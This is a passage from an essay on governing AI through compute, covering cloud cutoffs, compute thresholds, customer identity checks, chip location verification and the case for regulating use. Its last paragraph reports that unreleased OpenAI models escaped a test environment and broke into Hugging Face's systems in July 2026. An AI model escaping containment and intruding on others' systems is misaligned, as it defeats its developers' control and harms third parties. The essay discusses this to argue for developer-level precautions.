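A cloud company can also cut off a customer that has not broken its contract. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. An American company had briefly enforced European policy on an Indian one. People who welcome the Israeli decision may dislike the Indian one, but both depended on the ability to cut off a customer. A regulator has to give reasons and face appeals, while a cloud company's duties to the customer come mostly from a contract it wrote itself.

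### Why governments can control compute

Governments could use the lower layers deliberately, under public rules. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons:

- **It is detectable.** Training a frontier model takes buildings and power supplies that appear in satellite images.
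- **It is excludable.** A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and two owners can't use the same chip at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- **It is quantifiable.** A regulator can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform.
- **Few companies make it.** Rules on Nvidia, TSMC or ASML affect nearly everybody who wants a leading accelerator.

Sastry and colleagues write that governments can use this control to see who is able to train powerful models, to steer chips towards purposes they favour, and to enforce rules by withholding chips from those who break them. The United States already uses the last method against China through its export controls.

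Akimitsu concludes from the concentration figures that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are abroad or state-controlled, so governments fight over them with export controls and subsidies. This is true of ASML from a US perspective, but too strong for Nvidia, which faces competition investigations on three continents.

### Thresholds, identity checks and chip tracking

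A compute threshold applies extra rules to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose model passes it must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

California requires developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents. Those with revenue of more than $500 million a year must also publish their safety plans. New York passed a similar law. Both laws are at risk because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. He had already revoked President Biden's order that developers report training runs above the same threshold to the federal government.

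Identity checks would require a cloud company to find out who is renting its chips, much as a bank must know its customers. The US Commerce Department proposed this for foreign customers in January 2024, along with reports on their large training runs. It had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The export rule of November 2026 now makes some of these checks necessary, because a data centre abroad can't stay under the limit for Chinese companies unless it knows who its customers are and how much they rent.

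A location check would reveal whether a chip had left the country it was sold to. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. If smugglers had taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can't speed up the reply, so faking the location would require stealing the key. They could stop the check by unplugging the chip from the network, but the missing reply would be suspicious.

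| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ operations | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California threshold, 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York threshold, 10²⁶ | Passed, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| Federal reports on large training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Identity checks by American clouds | Proposed in January 2024; the 2026 export rule covers Chinese customers |
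| Location checks on exported chips | The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require them; Nvidia offers optional software |

### Objections to using compute

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a developer could now match a 10²⁶-operation model from October 2023 with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and would cost roughly $3 million at $3 per chip-hour. Cheaper chips also let more developers exceed the thresholds. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $8 million at the same price, so the EU's rules for the most powerful models could soon apply to fairly ordinary ones.

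Heim and Koessler (2024) reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a threshold should only decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Tests after training can show whether it is dangerous. The Commission can also change the EU's threshold without a new law and designate a model that falls below it. This answers the objection as long as officials update the threshold.

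Inference and distillation are harder to regulate. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it compute longer on each one, which adds nothing to the training total. It can also distil a large model into a small one and stay far below any threshold. Regulators could instead count all the chips a company has, since serving millions of people takes tens of thousands of accelerators. That would cover large businesses but not a small group running a capable open-weight model on a few machines.

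Tracking chips and customers also gives power to whoever holds the records. A government that knows where every accelerator is might next demand a way to switch it off, and other countries would then hesitate to buy. China has already questioned whether Nvidia's H20 contains back doors. Sastry and colleagues accept the danger and recommend leaving small users alone and collecting as little information as possible. A location check can meet this standard because it measures a distance without revealing what the chip is calculating. Identity checks reveal more, and their safety depends on limits that a later government could remove.

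The concentration that makes compute easy to control is also a danger. Regulators who rely on three or four companies to enforce their rules have a reason to tolerate those companies' dominance. Most of the control would also belong to the United States and a few allies, and other countries would have to live with their decisions. Defenders of compute governance can answer that the concentration exists anyway, and that public rules are better than leaving the decisions to Nvidia. They have a point, but regulators who depend on the concentration are unlikely to want to end it.

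### The case for regulating use

Many critics of compute rules think governments should concentrate on applications because the harm occurs there. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often can't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. A fraudulent email may look just like honest marketing and differ only in who sends it and why. Defences therefore work better close to the harm, for example in the recipient's email filter.

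Hiring supports the case for regulating how AI is used. A small model can discriminate as badly as a large one, so regulators could not find the problem with a compute threshold. A retailer that hires with AI knows the job, the applicants and the final decisions, while Nvidia would have to read private files to learn them. Rules on use also stay relevant when training methods change.

Courts can extend such rules up the supply chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American job applicant sued a maker of hiring software instead of the employers who had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The law was decades old and did not mention models or chips.

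Regulating use works less well when there is no product yet. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected. Laws against computer intrusion cover such an event, but they mostly apply after the damage is done. There was no deployer to supervise the models and no application for a regulator to inspect, so only rules on the developer or its computers could have required precautions beforehand.
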